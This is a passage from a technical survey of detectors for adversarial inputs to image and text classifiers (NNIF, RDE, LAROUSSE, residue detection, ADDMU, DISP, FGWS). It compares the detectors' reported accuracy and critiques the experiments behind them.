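| Attack | DkNN | LID | Mahalanobis | NNIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.937 | 0.923 | 0.999 | >0.999 |
| Changing the most effective pixels | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.964 | 0.975 |
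| DeepFool | 0.767 | 0.516 | 0.621 | 0.772 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.938 | 0.678 | 0.744 | 0.965 |
| Many gradient steps | 0.738 | 0.737 | 0.785 | 0.966 |
| Elastic-net (a Carlini–Wagner variant) | 0.784 | 0.511 | 0.629 | 0.749 |

Across all three datasets, NNIF had the highest AUC in 14 of 18 cases and tied for it in one more. On CIFAR-100, it leads LID and Mahalanobis distance by a very large margin for some attacks, but DkNN comes close to it on Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool and beats it on the elastic-net attack. Much of NNIF's lead over LID and Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from looking at nearby training examples in the last layer, which DkNN does without influence scores. NNIF improves on DkNN most clearly on the many-step attack, though part of that gain comes from using extra layers. With the last layer alone, NNIF's AUC on that attack is 0.831, compared with 0.738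 for DkNN.

Using more layers does not always improve detection. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-100, NNIF scored 0.842 with the last layer alone and 0.772 with all layers. The network classified 70.8% of the validation images correctly, so the regression had at most about 1,400 images to train on, half of them adversarial. Each extra layer adds 4M weights, and with so few images the regression may have fitted accidental patterns.

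To save time, Cohen and colleagues searched only 10,000 randomly chosen training images when they scored the test images, but all 49,000 when they trained the detector. A rank of 5,000 would then be halfway down the list during testing but only about a tenth of the way down during training. Shrinking all the ranks by the same factor doesn't affect the AUC of a detector that uses ranks alone, but it could change how much ranks contribute relative to distances in a detector that uses both.

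The tests also leave out normal images that the network misclassifies, which make up nearly a third of the CIFAR-100 test set. Like adversarial images, these have a wrong predicted label, so their helpful examples may also lie far away, and NNIF could raise false alarms on them in use. The same applies to text, where Tonni and Dras's target model mislabels 18% of unaltered MultiNLI pairs.

### Distance matters more than rank

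Cohen and colleagues also trained detectors on each of the four lists separately. The table gives their AUC on CIFAR-10 using only the last hidden layer.

| Features | One gradient step | Most effective pixels | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to helpful examples | 0.842 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| Ranks of helpful examples | 0.649 | 0.853 | 0.983 | 0.819 |
| Distances to harmful examples | 0.790 | 0.832 | 0.821 | 0.900 |
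| Ranks of harmful examples | 0.514 | 0.519 | 0.661 | 0.531 |
| All four | 0.878 | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.991 |

The distances to the helpful examples account for nearly all of the detector's performance. Against DeepFool, they reach 99.79% alone, compared with 99.82% for all four lists. The ranks of the harmful examples are almost useless. Cohen and colleagues explain that harmful examples usually belong to a different class from the one the network predicts, so they are far down the neighbour list for both normal and adversarial images.

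These results support the original hypothesis less well than the overall AUCs suggest. The hypothesis concerns whether helpful examples are also near neighbours, which their ranks measure directly. But the ranks detect three of the four attacks much less well than the distances do, and adding them to the distances changes the AUC by less than 0.001. The distances to the helpful examples may be large simply because the input is far from all the training examples of its predicted class, which probably include most of the helpful ones. Its nearest neighbours would then be far away too, and the helpful examples could still be among them.

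DeepFool is likely to produce such inputs because it stops just across the decision boundary, between the two classes. The network classified 99.75% of its training images correctly, so they probably form compact clusters with a wide gap between them. A useful control would replace the M most helpful examples with M random training examples of the predicted class. If the AUC stayed the same, the influence scores would be unnecessary. Cohen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

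### The text version

Tonni and Dras kept the algorithm but computed influence with the implementation that Han and colleagues had written for BERT. They looked up neighbours in only one of the layers they had added on top of BERT, and set M to 500. Each text therefore has a rank and a distance for each of 500 helpful and 500 harmful examples, or 2,000 features in total. They trained the regression on 8,000 texts in three of the four combinations of task and attack, and on 5,184 for word-altered inference pairs. Accuracy ranged from 73.5% on those pairs to 100% on misspelt reviews.

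The influence scores cover only 6,000 randomly chosen training examples, which is 30% of the training reviews but less than 2% of the training pairs for natural language inference. On MultiNLI, a list of the 500 most helpful pairs in the sample therefore extends, on average, to the 26,000th most helpful pair in the full training set. Only about ten of the 500 most helpful pairs in the full set would be in the sample.

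The text detector's helpful list covers a much larger share of the training examples than the image detector's did. It contains the top 8.3% of a 6,000-example sample (M = 500), compared with the top 0.06% of 49,000 training images (M = 30). Many of the examples on the text list probably have little individual effect on the prediction, and influence scores match the effects of retraining less well lower down the list, as Basu and colleagues found for images.

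### Why larger lists help on text

Tonni and Dras varied M and found that accuracy on reviews rose and then levelled off, while accuracy on inference pairs was still rising at M = 500. They contrast this with the image experiments, where they say much smaller values such as 30 worked better. This contrast holds for CIFAR-100 but is weaker for the other two datasets. Cohen and colleagues chose M separately for each attack, from values between 10 and 500, by AUC on validation images.

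| Image collection | Chosen M, lowest to highest | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 to 500 | about 4,900 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 to 50 | about 490 |
| SVHN | 50 to 300 | about 4,900 on average |

Tonni and Dras suggest that the difference may come from text tasks having fewer classes, or from their dependence on words that are far apart, but leave the question open. The number of classes is a plausible cause, because a list of 500 helpful examples would contain more images than a whole CIFAR-100 class. The list would therefore have to include other classes, whose distances mean something different. The sample of 6,000 texts contains roughly 3,000 reviews or 2,000 inference pairs of each class, enough to fill a list of 500 from one class. The difference in class size would also explain why the chosen values are so much higher on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, even though both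 contain photographs of similar objects.

The amount of training data for the detector probably matters too. With M = 500 and a single layer, the CIFAR-100 regression would have had more weights than training images. The text detectors had four training texts per weight, or 2.6 for word-altered inference pairs. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because two of the CIFAR-10 detectors used M = 450 and M = 500 with fewer than 1,900 images.

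Noise is another possible reason. If each influence score is unreliable, a list of 30 may contain many examples that don't belong there, and a longer list helps the regression average out the errors. Influence estimates may well be noisier for BERT than for a smaller image network, though neither paper measures this.

Accuracy rises on unseen texts, so some of the added features must carry information and the gain is not simply overfitting. But that information may have little to do with influence. A thousand distances from one text, half to examples that favour its predicted label and half to examples that oppose it, describe in detail where the text lies relative to the classes. The other representation-space detectors use far fewer numbers to summarise its position, with twelve for LID and four for MDRE. One test would be to keep M at 500 but average each of the four lists, leaving four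 features. If accuracy held up, the gain would come from the larger number of examples, whereas if it fell, the regression would depend on the detailed profile of ranks and distances.

### A detected text and a missed one

Tonni and Dras print the three most helpful and three most harmful training pairs, with their neighbour ranks, for several altered inference pairs. Two of the altered pairs come from the character attack.

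In the first example, the premise is that a firm's inventory strategy reflects how it manages risk, and the hypothesis is that its approach to risk can be inferred from that strategy. The attack introduced misspellings such as "itnventory" and "philkosophy" and changed the prediction from entailment to neutral, but NNIF detected it. In the second example, the premise is that a company guarantees its prices to distributors for only two weeks, and the hypothesis is that the distributor could lose out. Misspellings such as "guaantee" and "mehgod" changed the prediction from neutral to contradiction, and NNIF missed the attack.

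| | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt words | 5 | 13 |
| Ranks of the three most helpful pairs | 5,091; 266; 5,630 | 2,373; 4,706; 925 |
| Ranks of the three most harmful pairs | 1,346; 1,044; 5,623 | 1,336; 4,817; 268 |

The ranks presumably run from 1 to 6,000, the size of the sample. For the detected text, two of the three most helpful pairs are among the furthest from the input, as expected under NNIF. One of these two has the hypothesis "Tokyo Joe has been sued before", which has nothing to do with inventories. The helpful pairs for the missed text are somewhat closer on average, but none is among the 900 nearest. On these ranks alone, both texts should look suspicious. The six ranks shown are a small part of the 2,000 features, so they cannot explain why the detector caught one text and missed the other.

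The missed text also has far more misspellings, which a spelling checker would flag. Whether NNIF detects an attack evidently depends on more than how badly the attack has damaged the text.

Two further examples come from the word attack, and NNIF detected both. Across all four altered texts, the twelve most helpful pairs have an average rank of about 3,400, and the twelve most harmful about 2,800. Twelve random pairs would average about 3,000, give or take 500, so the most influential pairs for these texts are scattered much like random ones. This fits the hypothesis for adversarial inputs. Under the same hypothesis, the helpful pairs of normal inputs should be close to them, but Tonni and Dras do not list the ranks for the original texts, so we can't tell whether the attack changed anything.

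One training pair, about promotional material that belongs to the government, is among the three most harmful for both word-altered texts, although the two texts have unrelated subjects. This repetition would be very unlikely if every training pair had the same chance of being listed. It makes sense if some pairs are influential for many inputs, as Koh and Liang's formula implies for examples that the model fits badly. The neighbour rank of such a pair would reflect the input's position relative to a fixed point more than what caused this particular prediction.

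Tonni and Dras do not specify whether the text version uses the true label or the predicted one. The code by Han and colleagues, *Influence function analysis*, has a setting that replaces the true label with the predicted one, and they turn it on in their own experiments. Using the true label could make detection on reviews artificially easy, because the detector would be given the correct answer. If a positive review were altered to be classified as negative, its helpful examples would support "positive" while its representation would lie on the negative side. The large distance between them would then reveal the attack.

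The printed pairs suggest that Tonni and Dras used the predicted label. Three of the four texts were originally entailments, and the attack changed the model's prediction to another label. Of the nine most harmful training pairs for these three texts, at least six read like clear entailments, such as "But I am most serious" followed by "I'm not joking at all". Giving more weight to such pairs should normally make the model more likely to predict entailment, so they would count as harmful if influence was measured on the wrong prediction, but as helpful if it was measured on the true label. This evidence is indirect, because the paper does not print the training pairs' labels.

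### Running cost

Scoring 10,000 texts against 6,000 training examples takes 60 million influence scores. The four combinations of task and attack together need up to 219 million. At the speed Han and colleagues reported for BERT, sampling 6,000 training examples instead of 10,000 cuts the time for 10,000 texts from 69 days to about 42. Film reviews would probably take longer, since they can have 512 tokens and Han and colleagues limited inputs to 128.

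Both papers list the amount of computation NNIF requires as a major limitation. Cohen and colleagues write that NNIF must become much faster before it can be deployed, especially where decisions must be quick. The computation needed to train the detector grows with the number of training examples multiplied by the number of validation inputs. Once the detector is trained, each new input still requires a search through the training examples.

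Tonni and Dras rejected FastIF because it searches only among the input's nearest neighbours. If it searched the nearest 1,000, every helpful example would have a rank of 1,000 or less, for both normal and adversarial texts. This objection does not apply to FastIF's other two speedups, smaller LiSSA samples and parallel processing, because they would not limit the examples the search can find.

For every input, Han and colleagues' code also recomputes the gradient of the loss on each training example, even though these gradients do not depend on the input. Storing them would avoid this, but a gradient for the last four layers of BERT has about 28 million entries, so 6,000 of them would take up about 680 gigabytes. Methods such as GradSim and TrackStar compress the gradients, which makes storage practical. The detector would then compute one gradient for each new text and quickly compare it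 with the 6,000 stored ones. It might become less accurate, however, since GradSim gave the weakest rankings in the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different shortcut: storing in advance how strongly each training example influences each class. For a new input, the detector would find the nearest neighbours and average their stored values. This would be fast, but it has a similar weakness to FastIF, because all the influence information would come from the input's neighbours. The averages could still show that the neighbours favour a class other than the predicted one, but DkNN already measures something close to this.

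Researchers have continued to use neighbourhood information to detect adversarial images. *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, 2021) starts from the finding that an input's neighbourhood in representation space is correlated with whether the input is legitimate, and cites DkNN as an example. Finding neighbours takes one pass through the network and a distance search, so a detector that worked without influence scores would avoid most of NNIF's computation. The missing control experiment, which would replace the helpful examples with random examples of the predicted class, therefore matters for practical use as well as for the hypothesis.

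## Other detectors built on text representations

NNIF computes thousands of influence scores for every text it checks. Four other text detectors from 2022 and 2023 need much less computation. Robust density estimation, LAROUSSE and residue detection use the learned representation in the target model's last layer. ADDMU uses only the model's output probabilities. Its developers built it after finding that density and distance scores work best on texts that the target model classifies with low confidence.

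### Robust density estimation

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, started from the Mahalanobis score and examined why it might work poorly on text. They found that the 768 numbers in BERT's and RoBERTa's last-layer representations are highly redundant. Along some axes, the variance of the training data is only about 10⁻¹². Because the score divides by these variances, a tiny error in a class mean can dominate the score. A few outliers in the training data can also shift the mean away from most of the class and inflate the covariance.

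Their detector, robust density estimation (RDE), addresses both problems:

1. Compute the last-layer representation z of 8,000 training texts.
2. Reduce each representation to 100 numbers with kernel principal component analysis. This method measures how similar z is to each sampled text z_i, using exp(−γ‖z − z_i‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. It then finds the 100 combinations of these similarities that vary most.
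3. For each class, find the most tightly grouped subset containing slightly more than half of the texts, and estimate the mean μ and covariance Σ from that subset alone.
4. Score a new text by its log density under the class that the target model predicts:

ln p(z) = −½ (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) − ½ ln det Σ + constant.

A one-dimensional case shows why the third step matters. Suppose a class has six training values: −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 12. Their mean is 2 and their variance is 21.7, so a suspicious input at 8 has a squared distance of only 36/21.7 = 1.7. If the program keeps the five values with the smallest variance, it drops the 12. The mean becomes 0, the variance becomes 2, and the input's squared distance rises to 64/2 = 32.

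RDE differs from the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues in more than these two corrections.

| | Lee and colleagues | RDE |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | The representation itself | 100 kernel components |
| Covariance | One, shared by all classes | One per class |
| Examples used to estimate it | All training examples | The tightest half or so of a sample |
| Class used for the score | The closest | The predicted one |
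| Layers | Several, weighted by a logistic regression | The last one only |
| Labelled adversarial examples | Needed to set the weights | Not needed |

The term ½ ln det Σ is also new. With one covariance per class, it accounts for how widely each class spreads.

Yoo and colleagues' experiments covered four collections of texts, four word attacks and two target models. They left out two combinations because one attack produced too few adversarial examples, which leaves 30. They compared RDE with three other methods:

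- a plain Gaussian score without the two corrections
- the unpredictability of the text according to GPT-2
- FGWS, a detector that replaces rare words with common ones

RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations. In the other, FGWS had an AUC of 0.867 and RDE 0.866. The normal texts were a random sample of the test set, so they included some that the target model misclassifies. The table gives AUCs for detecting attacks on BERT by TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms.

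| Texts | Plain Gaussian | Kernel components only | Full RDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.945 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.935 | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| SST-2 (review sentences) | 0.798 | 0.863 | 0.877 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 0.665 | – | 0.964 |

Most of the improvement on the first three datasets comes from the kernel components. The plain Gaussian score fails badly on Yelp with BERT but reaches 0.963 with RoBERTa on the same attack, so its weakness depends on the network. It also differs slightly from Lee and colleagues' score, because it has one covariance per class and uses the predicted class.

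The first row seems to conflict with Tonni and Dras's results. Their last-layer Mahalanobis score classified only 54% of reviews correctly under a word attack. The plain Gaussian, also a single last-layer score, caught 86% of attacked reviews while flagging 10% of normal ones, an accuracy of about 88%. The last layer can therefore contain a strong signal on text, and Tonni and Dras's score probably failed for reasons specific to their experiment. The two dense layers they added on top of BERT may discard information that BERT's own last layer keeps. Their choice of normal texts, the originals of successful attacks, may also have made detection harder. Their word attack succeeded on only about 41% of reviews, whereas TextFooler fooled BERT on 99% of the reviews it attacked, so their normal texts were probably closer to the decision boundary than most reviews.

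### LAROUSSE: depth instead of a Gaussian

RDE still assumes that each class has a Gaussian shape. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, dropped that assumption and used data depth, a family of measures of how close a point is to the core of a distribution. They count Mahalanobis distance as one member of the family. Their detector, LAROUSSE, uses another member, halfspace-mass depth:

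D(x) = average of P(H) over random halfspaces H that contain x.

A halfspace H is everything on one side of a flat cut, and P(H) is the share of the class's training texts on that side. The closer a text is to the middle of its class, the more of those training texts tend to be on its side of a cut.

LAROUSSE estimates this average with 10,000 random directions. For each direction, it projects 32 training texts onto a line, places a cut at random in the middle half of their range, and records the share of texts on each side. To score an input, it averages the shares recorded for the input's side of each cut. As in RDE, the training texts are those of the predicted class.

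With training values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and cuts at 2.5 and 3.5, an input at 3 shares its side with three of the five values at both cuts, so its depth is 0.6. An input at 5 shares its side with three values at one cut and two at the other, so its depth is 0.5. An input at 50 also has a depth of 0.5, although its squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1,100, compared with 2 for the input at 5. Moving further in a direction beyond the outermost cut doesn't change the depth for that direction, which keeps any one direction from dominating the score. The method also does not need to invert a covariance matrix.

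Colombo and colleagues tested it on STAKEOUT, a benchmark they built by adding five attacks to the four that Yoo and colleagues used. The benchmark covers IMDB, AG News and SST-2, with BERT and RoBERTa as target models, and its attacks include misspellings and word replacements. The table averages over all texts and attacks. "False alarms" means the share of normal texts flagged when the detector catches 90% of the attacks.

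| Score | Computed from | AUC, BERT | False alarms, BERT | AUC, RoBERTa | False alarms, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unpredictability | The text | 0.761 | 58.4% | 0.777 | 56.0% |
| Mahalanobis | Last layer | 0.888 | 49.7% | 0.899 | 44.1% |
| Mahalanobis | Class scores | 0.901 | 32.3% | 0.900 | 31.9% |
| Halfspace-mass depth | Last layer | 0.920 | 32.1% | 0.934 | 29.0% |
| Halfspace-mass depth | Class scores | 0.919 | 35.8% | 0.928 | 32.1% |

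Depth clearly beats Mahalanobis distance in the last layer. But the Mahalanobis baseline used an ordinary mean and covariance, without RDE's kernel components or protection against outliers, so the table does not show that LAROUSSE is better than RDE.

The rows labelled "class scores" use only the two to four numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities. On BERT, Mahalanobis distance computed on these scores raises almost exactly as many false alarms as depth computed on all 768 dimensions of the text representation. Much of what the detectors pick up must therefore already be present in the model's output.

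Results also differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On SST-2, the false-alarm rate ranged from less than 10% for a strict version of TextFooler to more than 70% for the character attack of Pruthi and colleagues. For two attacks on IMDB, it varied by more than 30 percentage points depending on which normal texts the researchers sampled. Even with the best possible threshold, LAROUSSE misclassified 17.9% of texts on RoBERTa.

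### Residue detection

Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, study where an attack on text leaves traces in its representation. They order the principal axes of the training data by decreasing variance. The first few axes hold the information the classifier uses, so a successful attack must move the text along them. They argue that replacing words also moves the text along later axes, which barely affect the label, and call this side effect the residue. They expect little residue along the last axes, where the network suppresses nearly all variation.

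The detector is a logistic regression with 769 parameters, applied to the marker's vector from the last of twelve layers. Training requires an attacked version of each training text. To locate the signal, Raina and Gales kept only five neighbouring axes at a time in a classifier that assigns one of six emotions to tweets. The classifier was most accurate with the first axes, while the detector did best with roughly the fifth to the tenth. They call these axes central, although the tenth of 768 is still near the top. Six classes can be separated with at most five directions, so the residue seems to begin roughly where the class information ends.

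This differs from Kamoi and Kobayashi's image experiment, where the low-variance axes detected attacks as well as the full distance did. On text, these axes appear to be mostly noise for a detector, as both the tweets and a result from Yoo and colleagues suggest. When they reduced IMDB representations to 100 ordinary principal components, discarding the 668 axes with the least variance, the AUC against TextFooler rose from 0.945 to 0.952 on BERT and from 0.940 to 0.963 on RoBERTa.

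Raina and Gales report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are adversarial) and recall (the share of adversarial texts that are flagged). When half the texts are adversarial, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, so a detector that scores near 0.67 is little better than flagging everything.

| Task | Residue | Mahalanobis | Model uncertainty | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
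| IMDB reviews | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| AG News topics | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grading spoken English | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The residue detector performs best on four of the five tasks, but the attacks were heavy. On AG News, where Yoo and colleagues report a median text length of 44, the attack could replace 40 words. A classifier that learns 768 weights from labelled attacks also has an advantage over a detector that uses a single distance.

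However, that advantage did not help on images. Raina and Gales compared the two detectors on ordinary images, images reduced to four brightness levels, and tweets whose word vectors they altered directly in small continuous steps. The ranges cover weaker and stronger attacks.

| Input and attack | F1, residue | F1, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, replaced words | 0.80–0.84 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Tweets, small changes to word vectors | about 0.67 | 0.70–0.85 |
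| Images with four brightness levels, replaced pixels | 0.78–0.84 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Ordinary images, small changes to pixels | about 0.68 | 0.72–0.87 |

They conclude that the residue detector works for discrete inputs and Mahalanobis distance for continuous ones. A simpler possible explanation is the size of the change. Replacing words in tweets moved the word vectors about nine times as far as the smaller continuous attack did, and a larger change probably leaves more residue. Either way, the comparison suggests why a detector's ranking on images poorly predicts its ranking on text.

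### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Most text attacks stop once the label changes, so the target model usually assigns the wrong label only slightly more probability than the right one. Yin and colleagues found that RDE catches mainly adversarial texts where this gap is small. The ones it misses tend to have a large gap, as normal texts do.

To remove the shortcut, they let the attacks continue until the wrong label had a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 for the inference pairs of SNLI, and called the results far-boundary examples. In one sports comment, replacing "rock" with "trembles" changed the predicted topic with 57% confidence. Also replacing "still" with "again" raised the confidence to 95%. On SST-2, the extra edits barely affected how well the texts kept their meaning, which crowd workers rated on a scale from 1 to 5 at 3.96 for ordinary attacks and 3.90 for far-boundary ones.

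The table shows how the AUC on BERT changes when TextFooler continues past the decision boundary. "Softmax confidence" flags inputs whose highest output probability is low.

| Texts | Softmax confidence | RDE | ADDMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.880 → 0.819 | 0.865 → 0.815 | 0.888 → 0.880 |
| AG News | 0.975 → 0.915 | 0.970 → 0.925 | 0.986 → 0.978 |
| Yelp | 0.906 → 0.871 | 0.896 → 0.827 | 0.916 → 0.897 |
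| SNLI | 0.836 → 0.751 | 0.810 → 0.796 | 0.897 → 0.875 |

The loss in performance is greater at a fixed false-alarm rate. With 10% of normal texts flagged, RDE detects only 31.5% of attacks on Yelp, down from 72.0%. Yoo and colleagues had run a similar test on IMDB and found a smaller decline, with AUC falling from 0.977 to 0.947 for TextFooler on BERT.

Yin and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe the earlier detectors as worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. They compare RDE's F1 of 0.45 on SST-2 with the 0.50 that a coin toss would achieve, but a coin toss flags half of all normal texts. A detector that flags a random 10% of all texts has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.1, for an F1 of only 0.17. RDE's F1 is far higher, and its AUC of 0.815 is well above the 0.5 of random guessing.

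### ADDMU: two kinds of uncertainty

ADDMU assumes that a model's prediction on an adversarial text may be fragile even when the model assigns it high confidence. It measures this fragility in two ways.

Model uncertainty comes from running the same text through the target model several times with dropout on, so that a different random fifth of the units is off each time. If p_ij is the probability of class i in run j and p̄_i is its mean over N runs, then

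MU = average over classes of (1/N) Σ_j (p_ij − p̄_i)².

The researchers used ten runs, and averaged the result over ten lightly masked copies of the text.

Data uncertainty comes from leaving the model unchanged and hiding random words instead. With y as the original prediction and x_j as a masked copy,

DU = (1/N) Σ_j (1 − p_y(x_j)).

For most tasks, ADDMU used 100 copies of the text with between 10% and 40% of the tokens masked. It shares this step with search-based detectors and never uses hidden-layer activations.

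The two measures have different scales, so ADDMU converts each to a p-value, the share of clean training texts with at least as much uncertainty. It then multiplies the two p-values, q_m and q_d. If they were independent, a clean text would have a product of k or less with probability k(1 − ln k), which is the combined p-value. A text with q_m = 0.04 and q_d = 0.10 has a product of 0.004 and a combined p-value of 0.026. A text with an unremarkable q_m of 0.50 but a q_d of 0.01 has a combined p-value of 0.031, so strong evidence from one measure can produce a low combined value almost by itself. The two p-values are unlikely to be fully independent, which makes the combined value unreliable as a probability but doesn't affect how it ranks texts.

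On BERT, ADDMU had the highest AUC for all 32 combinations of texts and attacks, counting ordinary and far-boundary versions separately. Its average lead over earlier methods was 3.6 points on ordinary attacks and 6.0 on far-boundary ones. The comparison somewhat favoured ADDMU, because Yin and colleagues tuned its settings on about 100 attacked texts but left RDE at its published settings.

### Adversarial, or merely uncertain?

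Several results suggest that density and depth scores on text mostly find low-confidence inputs. In Yin and colleagues' tests of ordinary attacks on BERT, softmax confidence alone had a higher AUC than RDE in 11 of 16 cases. The STAKEOUT results for class scores fit this pattern, as does Yoo and colleagues' finding that RDE did much worse when they added failed attacks, which altered the text without changing its label. Some failed attacks are nearly identical to clean texts, though, so no detector could be expected to catch them.

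Confidence explains only part of RDE's performance. Against far-boundary examples, RDE beats softmax confidence in eight of the 16 cases, loses in six and ties in two. It does better in all four SNLI cases, by as much as 0.740 to 0.626, so on that dataset the representation contains information that the output probability lacks.

The far-boundary test does not fully separate the two explanations either. Yin and colleagues chose the thresholds so that adversarial and normal texts would have about the same average confidence. If the two groups had the same distribution of confidence, softmax confidence would have an AUC of about 0.5, but it still ranges from 0.626 to 0.915. This can happen even when the averages are equal. For example, four normal texts with confidences of 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 and 0.60 average about 0.90, as do four adversarial texts at 0.90 each, yet the adversarial text has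 the lower confidence in three quarters of the pairings. Matching each adversarial text with a normal text of the same confidence would be a stricter test.

The residue detector probably depends least on low confidence. The attack that Raina and Gales describe replaces a set number of words, even if the label changes before then. Their training data also apparently included attacked texts whose label did not change. Model uncertainty was a weaker signal than the residue on four of the five tasks, which we would expect if many of these texts were not near the decision boundary. The residue detector may instead be detecting the unusual wording that heavy synonym replacement produces.

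Some of the attacks that ADDMU misses are not adversarial, because they change the text's true sentiment. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel texts altered by BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose replacement words. People judged that the sentiment had changed in 59.7% of the SST-2 texts that ADDMU missed, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. For example, one attack turned "a bright sheen" into "a bad sheen", so the model's negative label was correct.

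The scores also depend on the target model. Yin and colleagues tried RDE on a BiLSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word in both directions. RDE's F1 against TextFooler was 0.156, about the same as flagging a random tenth of the texts, while ADDMU reached 0.937. Evidently, not all text classifiers have the geometry that makes RDE work on BERT and RoBERTa.

None of the four papers applies its score to the hidden states of a large language model that answers prompts, so their results don't show how well such scores would flag hostile prompts. RDE and LAROUSSE compare an input with training texts of its predicted class, but a prompt to a chatbot has no predicted class. A single Gaussian fitted to ordinary prompts would not need one. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested a similar label-free distance on images. However, a detector of this kind could not rely on closeness to a boundary between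 labels, which seems to explain much of the detectors' success on classifiers.

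## Search-based detectors: changing the words and watching the output

A search-based detector edits the input and runs the target model again. If an attacker had to choose words carefully to change the label, further small edits should often change it back, while an ordinary text should keep its label. The detectors differ mainly in which words they replace and what they replace them with.

One attacked sentence from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) can illustrate all of these detectors. A RoBERTa sentiment classifier labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS, an attack that replaces important words with dictionary synonyms, changed it to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labelled negative with 56.3% confidence.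 Both substitutes match the wrong sense of the original word, since "smart" can mean cheeky and "sweet" can describe a smell.

### DISP: repairing suspicious words

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, designed DISP to repair attacked texts before classification. It works in three steps:

1. A BERT model with a small classifier on top labels each word as altered or unaltered, based on its context.
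2. For each flagged word, a second BERT sees the two words on either side and predicts a vector of 300 numbers for the missing word.
3. DISP inserts the word whose vector is closest to the prediction.

In the example, DISP changed "impertinent" to "little", missed "odoriferous" and needlessly changed "a" to "the". The result is far from the original, but RoBERTa labelled it positive with 79.3% confidence.

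DISP relies on altered words looking out of place and resembling the alterations in its training data. Zhou and colleagues trained it on inserted, deleted and swapped letters, on random replacement words, and on replacement words with similar vectors. It finds misspellings more easily than word substitutions. On SST-2, its F1 for identifying altered words was 0.93 for inserted letters and 0.51 for replacement words with similar vectors. On IMDB reviews, the figures were 0.65 and 0.20.

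Even so, DISP raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews with similar-word replacements from 86.2% to 93.5%, close to the 93.8% BERT reached on unaltered reviews. DISP found only about a fifth of the altered words. Unless the alterations that fooled BERT were much easier to find than the rest, DISP must often have restored the correct label by changing other words.

Repair worked less well on SST-2, where the five kinds of attack reduced accuracy from 92.3% to an average of 63.5% and DISP raised it to 80.8%. Replacing every flagged word with the true original would have raised it to 84.3%, so missed alterations lowered accuracy more than poor replacements did. In one example of a poor replacement, DISP changed the misspelling "funtny" in a positive review to "silly" instead of "funny", and the classifier labelled the repaired text negative.

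Liu and colleagues later used DISP as a detector. As Tonni and Dras describe this version, it detects an adversarial text if the repaired text gets the same label as the original text. With two classes, this is equivalent to checking whether the repair changes the label, but with three it is stricter. If an attack changes "entailment" to "neutral" and the repair changes it to "contradiction", the attack counts as missed even though the repair changed the label. A deployed detector would not have the original text, so it would have to flag any change of label.

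### FGWS: replacing rare words with common ones

Mozes and colleagues noticed that word attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In the IMDB training data, the words that Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack replaced had a mean log frequency of 6.5, or about 665 occurrences, while the substitutes had a mean of 3.7, or about 40. This is probably partly because common words have many rarer synonyms.

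Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) reverses the process. It selects every word whose frequency in the target model's training data is below a threshold, and collects dictionary synonyms and words with similar vectors. It then inserts the most frequent candidate, provided that this is more common than the word it replaces. If X is the input, X′ the edited text and y the label predicted for X, FGWS flags X when

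f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ,

where f(·)_y is the probability of label y. Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of normal validation texts. They chose the frequency threshold using texts altered by a simple synonym attack, so the method needs some attacked texts for tuning.

In the example, FGWS restored both original words, and the probability of "negative" fell by 0.562, from 0.563 to about 0.001. Detection does not require restoring the exact words, because FGWS measures only the change in probability.

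The table compares FGWS with DISP on attacks against RoBERTa. The last column gives the share of attacks that FGWS caught while flagging about 9% of normal IMDB reviews and 11% of normal SST-2 sentences.

| Texts and attack | F1, DISP | F1, FGWS | Attacks caught by FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic | 0.783 | 0.854 | 81.5% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 0.754 | 0.823 | 76.4% |
| SST-2, genetic | 0.677 | 0.677 | 57.0% |
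| SST-2, PWWS | 0.696 | 0.742 | 65.6% |

FGWS is simpler than DISP and usually better, but it only addresses word substitution. Misspellings such as "appr0priate" are also rare words, but FGWS can't replace them with synonyms because they aren't in a dictionary. An attacker could also evade FGWS by choosing substitutes as common as the original words. When Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks in this way in preliminary tests, the attacks became substantially weaker because they had fewer words to choose from.

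### RS&V: voting over random synonyms

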